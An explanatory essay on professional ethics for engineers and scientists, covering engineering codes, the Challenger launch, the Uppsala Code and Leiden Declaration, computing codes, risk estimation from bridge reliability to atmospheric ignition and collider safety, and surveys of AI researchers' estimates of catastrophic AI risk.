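# Professional ethics for scientists and engineers: choosing projects and carrying them out, from bridges to AI

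## What scientists and engineers owe the public

Professional ethics for scientists and engineers covers which projects they may accept, how much care the work demands, and whom they must warn when something looks dangerous. Engineering has the most developed rules, because engineers have long built things that strangers must rely on. Scientists debated their duties with new urgency after the atomic bombs of 1945, especially whether researchers bear any responsibility for what other people do with their discoveries. People who develop artificial intelligence (AI) make products that strangers use, as engineers do, but most of them work under the looser customs of research and software.

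### What makes an occupation a profession

Ethicists use the word "professional" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it means anyone who earns a living at something. Marcus Schultz-Bergin, in *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter on engineering ethics, gives a profession three features: expertise that takes long study and calls for judgement beyond routine, substantial self-regulation, and service to some vital public good. These features are connected. Someone without training in structural engineering cannot tell whether a bridge is safe to cross, and has to trust the people who designed it and the people who check it. Society therefore leaves much of the judging to other engineers, whose associations help set the standards for entry, write codes of ethics and discipline members. In return, the profession promises to use this considerable power for the public.

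Everyone has a duty not to endanger others, but the duties described here apply only to members of particular professions. A doctor, because of her role, must also treat people in need, a duty that a passer-by does not have. An engineer's extra duty is to put public welfare above her employer's finances in her professional decisions, including those the law does not cover.

Engineers' legal and professional duties overlap but are not identical. Some engineering standards, such as building codes, have legal force. In negligence cases, courts also apply the profession's standard of care, which is the quality of service that normally competent practitioners in good standing would provide at that time and place and in those circumstances. Expert witnesses, who are practitioners themselves, tell judges what that standard is. An engineer is liable for harm that results from skipping a test competent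 colleagues would have run, but not for equally serious harm that occurs even though she did everything they would have done. A profession may require more of its members than the law does, but it can't require what the law forbids. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, prohibited competitive bidding for engineering work until a federal court struck down the rule for interfering with rights that antitrust law protects.

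Schultz-Bergin mainly stresses how the commitment changes a professional's reasoning, and takes his example from Michael Davis, who has written at length on engineers' codes. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, unanimously advised against launching. The O-rings that sealed the boosters' segments had eroded worst on the coldest earlier launch, and the company had done almost no testing below 40°F (about 4°C). Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them. Then the space centre pressed for a launch, and Lund's boss told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. In this account, Lund received no new test results between his two decisions, but he had stopped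 putting the astronauts first.

### The engineers' code, and one bridge

The NSPE code, as revised in July 2019, sets out six fundamental canons. The first, which engineers' codes share and which can be called the public-safety rule, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Only this canon uses the word "paramount", which places public safety ahead of the interests of client and employer. The other five canons require engineers to work only where they are competent, make public statements only in an objective and truthful manner, act as faithful agents for each employer or client, avoid deception, and conduct themselves honourably and lawfully.

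Engineers still have a real duty of loyalty to their clients. An engineer keeps the client's secrets, discloses her conflicts of interest, and tells the client when she believes a project will not succeed. Rule II.1.a of the code covers conflicts between loyalty and safety. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The confidentiality rule has an exception for disclosures that the law or the code authorizes or requires, so she can't use it as a reason to stay silent. She has to work out for herself which authority is appropriate.

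Suppose a county asks an engineering firm for a two-lane road bridge and states in writing the maximum weight of the trucks it must carry, how many will cross each day, and for how many years. The engineer knows who the client is and how the bridge will be used. A published design standard sets the loads she must assume and the margin of strength the structure must keep above them, so she doesn't choose the margin herself and the county can't negotiate a lower one. She may take the job only if she is qualified in that kind of structure. If the foundations need a specialist, she may still coordinate the whole project, but the specialist signs and seals the foundation plans, so that each seal shows who is responsible for which part.

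Suppose the county runs short of money and asks for lighter girders than the standard allows. Under the code, the engineer may not complete, sign or seal such plans, and if the county insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. If an inspector finds after the bridge opens that it may collapse soon, she has what Schultz-Bergin calls a duty to warn, which overrides any confidentiality she owes her client. American states register engineers, and NSPE requires engineers to follow the registration laws. A state board can suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer whose negligence puts people at risk, and without a licence she can no longer seal plans for the public.

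Seals, standards and licensing are each weaker without the others. Without a standard behind it, a seal on a design would attest only to one person's opinion, and a standard would be only advice if nobody could lose a licence for ignoring it.

The NSPE code has much less on whether something should be built. Engineers must "at all times strive to serve the public interest", and NSPE encourages them to follow principles of sustainable development. But an engineer who designs a sound, lawful bridge that will mainly carry an army into an unjust war breaks no specific rule of practice. Codes can change on this point. The Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), a British body, revised its code in April 2026, and according to ICE (2026) all members must now give the environment full regard in their decisions, on a par with health and safety. The revision also added guidance on AI, but only for engineers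 who use it as a tool and remain accountable for the result, not for the people who build it.

### Science without a client

Most scientists work with none of the bridge engineer's apparatus. A physicist who measures how a nucleus absorbs neutrons may have a funder, but the funder seldom writes down what the result must do, for whom and within what limits. No state board licenses physicists. There is usually no finished product to inspect, only a paper that anyone may read and put to uses its author never hears about. (Researchers who run clinical trials or work under contract to a company are closer to the engineer's position.)

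Scientists have duties to one another. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, the philosopher Heather Douglas (2003) lists the duties that come with the role: to report data honestly, share important results, respond to valid criticism, review colleagues' papers, and train the next generation. Hardly anyone disputes them, and the scientific community deals harshly with proven fraud. But these duties all serve the search for reliable knowledge, and none is owed to the public in the way an engineer's first duty is.

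For decades many scientists thought this was right. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, argued in 1947 that understanding nature takes everything human beings have, so they can accept no handicaps in the attempt, and that artificial limits on subject matter were "unthinkable". Douglas reads him as asking society to release scientists from other moral claims in return for the knowledge they produce. In the University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (2014), Douglas reports hearing a more casual version from scientists: "I just develop the technology", and its use is up to others. On this view, knowledge is neutral. The same nuclear physics serves a power station and a bomb, and responsibility starts with whoever chooses the bomb. Research that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends is usually called dual use.

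The claim that scientists are exempt from ordinary duties has some plausibility, because some roles do release people from them. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crime need not report it, though the rest of us should. Douglas uses this same comparison to argue against the claim. The lawyer's exemption works because a rigid adversarial system gives police and prosecutors the job of uncovering the crime. Science has no equivalent system. Someone would have to oversee research on the public's behalf, and since many of the choices that matter are made during the research itself (which method to use, how to classify an ambiguous result, what to do about possible error), the overseer would have to work inside the laboratory. Scientists would then lose most of the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect. So they can either carry the general responsibility themselves or hand it over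 along with their autonomy.

Douglas also argues that knowledge is not the supreme value, since nobody would hand over children for biochemical testing however much it taught us. That is true, but a follower of Bridgman could accept every limit on how experiments treat their subjects and still deny any duty concerning what strangers do with the results ten years later. The argument from autonomy also covers those later uses.

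### What "foreseeable" requires

To work out which unintended consequences scientists are responsible for, Douglas borrows the ideas of recklessness and negligence from law and from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but through their own fault. In her example, a man sets fire to a dry field in summer to clear the brush. He is reckless if he knows the fire may spread, and negligent if the possibility never occurs to him, because it should have. In both cases he is responsible for his neighbour's loss, even though he didn't intend it.

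Researchers have a duty to consider what may follow if their work succeeds or turns out to be wrong, and to act so that the good outweighs the harm. This duty covers only what a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen. Someone who lights a fire in dry grass need not predict whose barn will burn, only that the fire could reach a barn. Likewise, a virologist can foresee that a method for making a virus spread more easily might be misused without knowing who would misuse it.

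John Forge reached a similar position by a different argument in his book *The Responsible Scientist* (2008). In a review also titled *The Responsible Scientist*, Arribas-Ayllon and Gunnarsdóttir summarize his argument that scientists are responsible for outcomes they foresee as well as those they intend, and that ignorance excuses them only if they were in no position to know. Any scientist today can be expected to know that science affects people, since grant applications are full of promises that it will. Forge also holds pure researchers no less responsible than applied ones.

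Forge's view faces an objection from Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher, which is probably the best one available to defenders of neutrality. Polanyi argued that nobody knows in advance what a study will find or how others will use the finding. Forge rejects the first claim because experiments rely on nuclei, compounds and viruses behaving in predictable ways. He partly accepts the second, concluding that scientists can sometimes, but not always, foresee where their research will lead. People who apply for a patent have to foresee applications of their work, which shows that foresight is often possible, but it may not be when several lines of research converge into something new.

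That result is modest, and Forge's reviewers complain that it is soft. They also object that he treats the scientist as a lone chooser, when real researchers work inside institutions that press them to deliver, compete for money and sometimes hide information from them. This second objection is a reason not to blame a junior researcher for a programme whose purpose her superiors concealed, but it doesn't apply if she knew the purpose or if the grant proposal stated it.

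Douglas thinks the reasonable-person standard may be easier to apply to scientists than to ordinary citizens, because scientists belong to close-knit communities that constantly discuss the implications of their work, so one can check what a competent colleague would have thought of. But this test sets a low bar for members of a community that never discusses harm. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Maurice Chiodo (2026) recalls calculating the minimum radius of a bomb made from fissile material as an undergraduate, in a course that didn't discuss what such knowledge could be used for. He later started an optional ethics course for mathematicians at Cambridge, and most colleagues he approached about the idea showed almost no interest. If negligence means falling short of what one's peers would have considered, mathematicians taught in this way could hardly be negligent. The standard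 has to be what a competent person would foresee if they considered the possible harms, even if people in their field rarely do so.

### How scientists' codes treat the choice of project

Here scientists' codes go further than NSPE's. They have no engineers' seals or design loads to regulate, so they focus on whether to do the research at all.

A few scientists from several disciplines developed the Uppsala Code in meetings at Uppsala University in Sweden between 1981 and 1984. Tibell, Rydén and colleagues (1984) published it in the *Journal of Peace Research* as *The Uppsala Code of Ethics for Scientists*, and Fawcett (1994) reprints its introduction in *The ethics of science and scholarship*. Under the code, each scientist must try sincerely to judge the possible consequences of her research, make those judgements known, and refrain from research that she deems unethical. The drafters admit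 that the assessment is "always difficult and sometimes impossible", and that scientists do not usually control how others apply their results. They doubt that supporting weapons development is ethically defensible. They also ask the scientific community to stand by colleagues who stop their research because they judge it unethical, which is sensible because a scientist who refuses can lose her funding or her job.

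The weak point of the Uppsala Code is that each scientist judges her own work. *The Uppsala Code and AI Ethics*, an essay by an AI researcher written soon after the European Commission published its draft AI rules in 2021, applies the code to AI. It reads the code as an appeal to avoid research that leads to ecological harm or weapons, or that conflicts with basic human rights, and finds that most AI research passes the tests on ecology and weapons. The human-rights clause is harder to apply. Facial recognition can help blind people but can also serve mass surveillance, and the code does not settle which should count for more. The essay ends by preferring regulation to individual conscience. Nobody can enforce the code either, because signing up to such codes is voluntary and not binding, as Uppsala University notes on its research-ethics site.

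Forty-two years later, mathematicians drew up a narrower successor, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a September 2025 conference at the Lorentz Center in Leiden, with around 60 participants from ten countries. Jim Portegies convened a smaller working group, which spent the next eight months on the text and released it in June 2026. Most of the declaration's advice to individuals concerns good research practice, such as disclosing the use of AI tools and giving proper credit. The eleventh recommendation, however, is that mathematicians should evaluate the ethical consequences of their research as best they can "and if necessary withdraw from harmful work".

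The declaration explains why mathematicians might withdraw from work on formal proofs. A formal proof spells out every step in a precise language, so a computer can check it without human help. AI companies can therefore generate huge numbers of problems, check the answers automatically and use the results to train their models. They often assume that skill at proving theorems will carry over to general reasoning. Some of the resulting general-purpose models are then sold for uses that the drafters list as warfare, oppression, mass surveillance and the undermining of democracy. The drafters warn that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit in these uses.

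The declaration acknowledges that many mathematicians did not expect their work to end up in such systems. That is a fair excuse for past work, but a weaker one for work done after reading the declaration, which describes how a library of proofs comes to be used in a commercial model. On the reasonable-person test, the harm has become easier to foresee. But the declaration does not define harmful work or specify how large a contribution must be before a mathematician should withdraw it, so one whose theorem is among millions in a training set could reasonably conclude that the declaration requires nothing of her.

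### The computing codes

Two codes apply more directly to AI developers. The first is the current code of the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM (2018). The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) adopted an adapted version in January 2019, largely by replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". Under both codes, the public good is the paramount consideration, and members should avoid harm, report signs of risk in a system, and consider whether they need to blow the whistle if leaders do not act.

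The texts part ways on personal data. ACM wants professionals to use it "only for legitimate ends and without violating the rights of individuals and groups". AAAI's corresponding sentence requires only that the use accord with applicable laws and regulations. Where a country has weak privacy law, an AI professional who follows AAAI's sentence has less to live up to than a programmer who follows ACM's, and a duty that stops where the law stops is not doing what professional duties are for. (Elsewhere AAAI keeps the broader language on rights, so a careful reader could still reach ACM's answer.)

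AAAI's code goes further on choosing projects than NSPE's, which gives a bridge engineer nothing as explicit about turning down a job that meets every standard. Under AAAI's code, a professional's own ethical judgement "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment". If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. If misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to build the system.

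The engineering code is firmer than the computing codes on enforcement. NSPE's rules use "shall" where ACM's and AAAI's use "should". An engineer who knows of an alleged violation must report it, while an AAAI member who recognizes a breach "should consider" doing so. An ACM committee rules on complaints that someone has violated its code, and AAAI's listed penalties are suspension and expulsion. Whether either kind of code changes what people do is an empirical question, but engineers stand to lose more by violating theirs. AI developers generally need no licence, though some people have proposed requiring one. For now, a developer expelled from AAAI can keep working on the same model, while an engineer who loses her licence needs someone else to seal her bridge designs.

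## Estimating a project's harms and judging the risk

Before deciding whether to take on a project, an engineer or scientist has to work out what harm it could do. The county's road bridge, for example, could collapse by accident under ordinary traffic. A haulier could misuse it by sending across a truck far heavier than the posted limit. The client could want it for a harmful purpose, such as carrying an army into an unjust war. Even if the bridge works as planned, it can have wider social effects, such as drawing traffic away from a town whose shops depend on it. It helps to list these harms separately because their remedies differ, and a remedy for one can worsen another. Stronger girders make a collapse less likely, but they also make the bridge better able to carry tanks.

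For each harm, the practitioner asks who would bear it, how likely it is and how large it would be. She then compares the risk with the level society accepts and asks whether the people exposed have agreed to it. These people often have little power over the project. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts questioned over three rounds in late 2025 judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to 24 risks from AI. They assigned the most responsibility for dealing with those risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

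No project is free of risk, so the comparison needs a standard of acceptable risk, meaning the remaining danger that a society, code or regulator permits, given the benefits, the cost of reducing the danger further, and the consent of those exposed. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a worker should not ordinarily face more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year from the job, and that a member of the public on whom others impose a risk should not face more than 1 in 10,000. Workers know something about the job's dangers and are paid to face them, which helps to justify their higher limit. The Executive treats a yearly risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limits, whoever runs the activity must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

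### A bridge's chance of collapse

Structural engineers can put a number on one of these harms. Neither the strength of a girder nor the load on it is a fixed quantity, because steel varies from batch to batch and traffic varies from day to day. Engineers describe each by its mean and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values scatter around the mean. (The square of the standard deviation is the variance.) The reliability index, written β, says how far strength exceeds load, measured in standard deviations of the difference between them:

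β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

Suppose a girder has a mean strength of 200 units with a standard deviation of 20, and the heaviest load it will carry in 50 years has a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 15. The difference between the means is 100. The variances, 400 and 225, add up to 625, and the square root of that is 25. The reliability index β is therefore 100 ÷ 25, or 4.0. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the load will exceed the strength is about 3 in 100,000.

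EN 1990, the Eurocode for the basis of structural design, recommends a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures, which means a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The girder meets this target. The target rises to 4.3 where a collapse would have very serious consequences, as in a grandstand, and falls to 3.3 for buildings that people seldom enter, such as farm stores. Most engineers never calculate β for a particular job because the code's safety factors already account for the target. The designer multiplies the expected loads by these factors, divides the expected strengths by them, and checks that the structure still holds.

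These probabilities are nominal, meaning that engineers can use them to compare designs but not to predict how many bridges will collapse. They depend on the extreme tails of the two distributions, where there are hardly any measurements, and they are very sensitive to the inputs. If the load's standard deviation were 25 instead of 15, β would drop to 3.1 and the failure probability would rise to about 9 in 10,000, nearly thirty times as high.

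The calculation also leaves out gross human error, such as a misread drawing or a missing row of bolts. EN 1990 states that the actual frequency of failure depends significantly on such errors. If one design in 1,000 contains a serious mistake that nobody catches, and one in ten of those structures collapses, that adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, about three times the girder's calculated risk. Having a second engineer check the drawings independently would reduce this added risk, whereas refining the formula would not.

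Even so, code writers set such targets partly by calculating β for existing designs that had performed well for decades. A structure with a β of 3.8 is therefore roughly as safe as those people have long been willing to use.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project had no such experience. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air and make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical division, quickly judged this out of the question, but others were assigned to study it in more detail.

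Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. It compares how fast fusing nuclei supply energy to the hot air with how fast electrons radiate energy away. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. No one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that the nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

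LA-602 gives the margin as a "safety factor", the ratio of losses to gains, which falls as low as about 1.6 at a temperature of roughly 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and even if one could, light would carry off still more of the electrons' energy and quench the reaction. The report calls it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it also mentions the "absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and recommends further work. It dates from 1946, so the physicists had relied on earlier versions of the calculation for the first bomb test, in July 1945.

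Another number associated with this story comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. In her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. But she also quotes him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind, which seems to rule out any acceptable level of risk. Bethe denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability. In a 1991 interview, which the Physics Forums user undefined314 quotes, he called ignition "incredibly impossible".

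Bethe's account is more reliable, because LA-602 contains no probability, only a ratio of energies. If Compton did name a figure, it was most likely a limit on the risk he would accept, which readers later mistook for an estimate. That limit is high, because with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

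### The chance that the argument is wrong

Bethe was almost certainly right about nitrogen, but it is harder to say how confident anyone should have been in 1945. The same difficulty arises whenever a calculation gives a tiny probability of an enormous disaster.

When an expert report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

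P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is still about one in a billion, but the second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

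A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They divide the possible errors into bad calculations, inadequate models and inadequate theories, and use the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 as their example of an inadequate model. Its designers at Los Alamos, which had produced LA-602 eight years earlier, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The yield was 15 megatons because they had neglected reactions involving lithium-7, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were highly competent, knew the stakes, and worked in one of the most exact sciences.

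Particle colliders are a closer parallel to the atmosphere question. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, some people worried that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the moon or stars. The argument took around 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had run for five years. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

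Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. That is a reason for some caution about the method, because its result depends heavily on P(X given not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and nobody knows how to estimate it. A critic may reasonably think that most flaws in a safety paper have no bearing on whether the planet survives, and put that chance far below 1 in 1,000. The critic would then need to justify a much lower number, and the calculation shows how low. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, Ord and colleagues suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw must then stay below 0.15%.

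Physicists improved the LHC's safety case by adding more arguments. The first argument in the main analysis of black holes is that any the machine made would evaporate. If that's wrong, cosmic rays must have been making lasting black holes too, evidently without harm. The LHC's black holes could be more dangerous than those only if black holes quickly shed their electric charge, and current physics suggests that they couldn't. If that fails too, the survival of very dense stars shows that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. Quoting a smaller probability adds very little. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that confident in a chain of physical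 reasoning.

Ord and his co-authors argue that this reasoning gives no grounds for worrying about dropping a pencil, even though nobody can be completely certain that doing so won't end the world. No known mechanism connects pencils with catastrophe, so *not* dropping one seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. They also concede that their own paper might be mistaken. If there is only a 10% chance that they're right, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

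The correction matters only for extreme estimates. If a sound-looking argument gives a 10% risk, allowing for flaws barely changes it. The correction also lowers very high estimates. Someone who is 99.9% sure of disaster should ask how likely her argument is to be wrong. If there is a 5% chance that it is, and the risk would then be 10%, her overall estimate should be about 95%, which makes survival nearly fifty times as likely as she had thought.

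### What AI researchers estimate

For the worst outcomes from AI, there is no calculation like LA-602 to check, because nobody has a model that predicts what a future AI system will do. Instead, people have asked AI researchers for their opinions. The largest series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, has run four rounds since 2016. The group conducted the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

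Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, states that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 answered, a response rate of 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580. Respondents saw one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The basic version, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* quotes in full, asks how likely respondents think it is that further progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant adds "within the next 100 years", and another asks specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

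The median answer to the main question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, raised by a minority of very high answers. Across all three variants, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

People often shorten the survey question when they repeat the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the 10% also covers outcomes in which AI pushes humanity permanently aside without killing everyone. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low.

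AI Impacts offers decent evidence that worried researchers were not more likely to answer its survey, although nine in ten of those invited did not reply. Its invitations don't mention risk, and in 2023 the respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everybody else. Estimates from a self-selected group can be very different. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found a mean of 50.5% before the talk at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023, who answered a slightly different question. The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents researchers at the companies that train the most capable models, because they now publish less at those six venues. Some of those companies' employees give similar figures in public, according to the Los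 Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The spread of answers is a more serious problem than who replied. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known figures' estimates of the probability of AI doom, which range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), though they don't all define doom the same way. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a newspaper survey that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a Swedish university, put the probability at 60–80%. Others thought it was low, and some said too little was known to give a figure.

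Answers also change with the wording. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked when every occupation could be fully automated, they said 2098, though the two events are nearly the same. AI Impacts also discusses an experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave another group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts notes that it knows of only one such result, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject don't give lower numbers than the rest. That is some reason to believe the researchers mean what they say, but an engineer would not accept a load figure that depended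 so heavily on how the question was asked.

These survey medians are opinions, because they start from guesses about an event that has never happened, and there is no series of smaller disasters to test the guessers against. A reliability index, by contrast, starts from measured strengths and loads, and other engineers can repeat the measurements. Survey figures need care even when the question is less extreme. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if nothing much changes, but "catastrophe" there includes any loss above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

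Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that those that aren't resemble religious arguments. This is a fair complaint about anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is small, though, and a company that releases a powerful system is also acting on a guess, usually an unstated one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the situation with the Challenger launch. The engineers who warned against that launch also had no large statistical trials, only expert judgement about a few worrying flights, and waiting for a proper probability before objecting would have meant letting the launch go ahead. They did have eroded O-rings to point to, which are better evidence than a survey. Still, the surveys show that some people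 who work in AI take the danger seriously, and that is enough to justify investigating it properly.

### Benefits, precaution and the cost of waiting

Once there is an estimate, however rough, someone has to decide whether the project is worth the risk. Expected-value reasoning multiplies each outcome's probability by how good or bad it is, then adds up the results. A major advantage of this method is that it includes the harm done by *not* building. Suppose a bridge has a 7 in 100,000 chance of collapsing over 50 years, and a collapse would kill 100 people. That is 0.007 expected deaths. Suppose also that the winding road drivers use now kills one person every ten years, and the bridge would prevent these deaths. Delaying the bridge for a year to strengthen it would then lead to 0.1 expected deaths on the road, about fourteen times as many as the strengthening could prevent even if it eliminated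 the risk of collapse.

The Rio Declaration, which governments agreed in 1992, states a moderate version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. A stronger version forbids any activity until its makers prove it safe. In the case of the winding road, that rule would forbid both building the new route and keeping the old one, since the old one isn't safe either. Precaution is most persuasive where a mistake would be final, because no one could learn from it and do better next time.

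People sometimes object that taking catastrophe seriously lets anyone block anything by inventing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a mugger who promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance he is honest seems to justify handing over your wallet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. That is partly right, but those probabilities are only claims, and a critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion will still object. She should then explain why so many researchers are wrong by such a large factor.

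Expected-value reasoning and precaution lead to the same conclusion about AI more often than their supporters expect. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and roughly 60 million die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, delaying it by a year would mean losing 60 million lives. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.7 percentage points, counting only people alive today. If the benefits were more modest, a much smaller reduction would be enough.

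Nobody knows how much safer a year's delay would make AI. It could help a lot if researchers used the time well, or not at all if they didn't. This uncertainty, along with different views of the benefits, may explain why people who give similar risk estimates disagree about policy. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% preferred slower development, and 29% preferred the current pace. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 68% in the 2023 round thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

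For an ordinary bridge, where records are good and mistakes can be repaired, expected value is the better guide, and excessive caution kills people. For an irreversible harm with a plausible mechanism, engineering practice supports precaution's burden of proof, which the winding-road objection doesn't refute. The designer has to show that the girders are strong enough, rather than the county having to prove that they are too weak, and the bridge stays unbuilt until she can produce a credible failure probability. The target of 7 in 100,000 is about 1,400 times lower than the researchers' median of 10%. The two numbers measure different things, but a developer who believed the risk was anywhere close to 10% would need an extraordinary justification for going ahead.

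### Engineering as an experiment on the public

Even if a project's benefits outweigh its harms, it may still be wrong to expose people to a risk they never agreed to. The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger made this point central to their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They regard every engineering project as a social experiment. Engineers work in partial ignorance, because models are imperfect, materials vary and people use products in unexpected ways. They find out how well a design works by putting it into use. Unlike laboratory experiments, these usually have no control group, and the experimenters can't choose who takes part.

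If engineering is an experiment on people, then engineers, like medical researchers, must get their subjects' informed consent. Martin and Schinzinger require consent to be voluntary and to come from someone who is competent to decide and has all the information a reasonable person would want, in a form she can understand. A driver who reads a bridge's weight limit and takes another route has made something like an informed choice. Most cases are less clear, such as that of a family living under the bridge, who can't avoid the risk by changing their route. Asking everyone in a county individually wouldn't work, since one refusal would stop the bridge, even for those who want it. For large groups, Martin and Schinzinger therefore accept consent by proxy, from a body that represents people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk.

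In practice, an elected government usually acts as the proxy by adopting a design standard after public consultation. This works tolerably for bridges because the risk is familiar, the code is public, and most of the people exposed to the risk can vote. It works less well when the harm crosses borders or falls on people not yet born. It also works badly for new technology, because nobody can give informed consent to dangers that the makers don't understand. The makers can then only disclose what they don't know and let people decide whether they want the experiment to continue.

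The atomic bomb project met none of these conditions. Because the project was secret, the physicists could not tell the public about the ignition question, let alone ask whether people accepted the risk. Ignition would also have killed the citizens of every neutral country. Wartime may excuse the secrecy, but a few physicists would still have set the limit of three in a million for everyone else.

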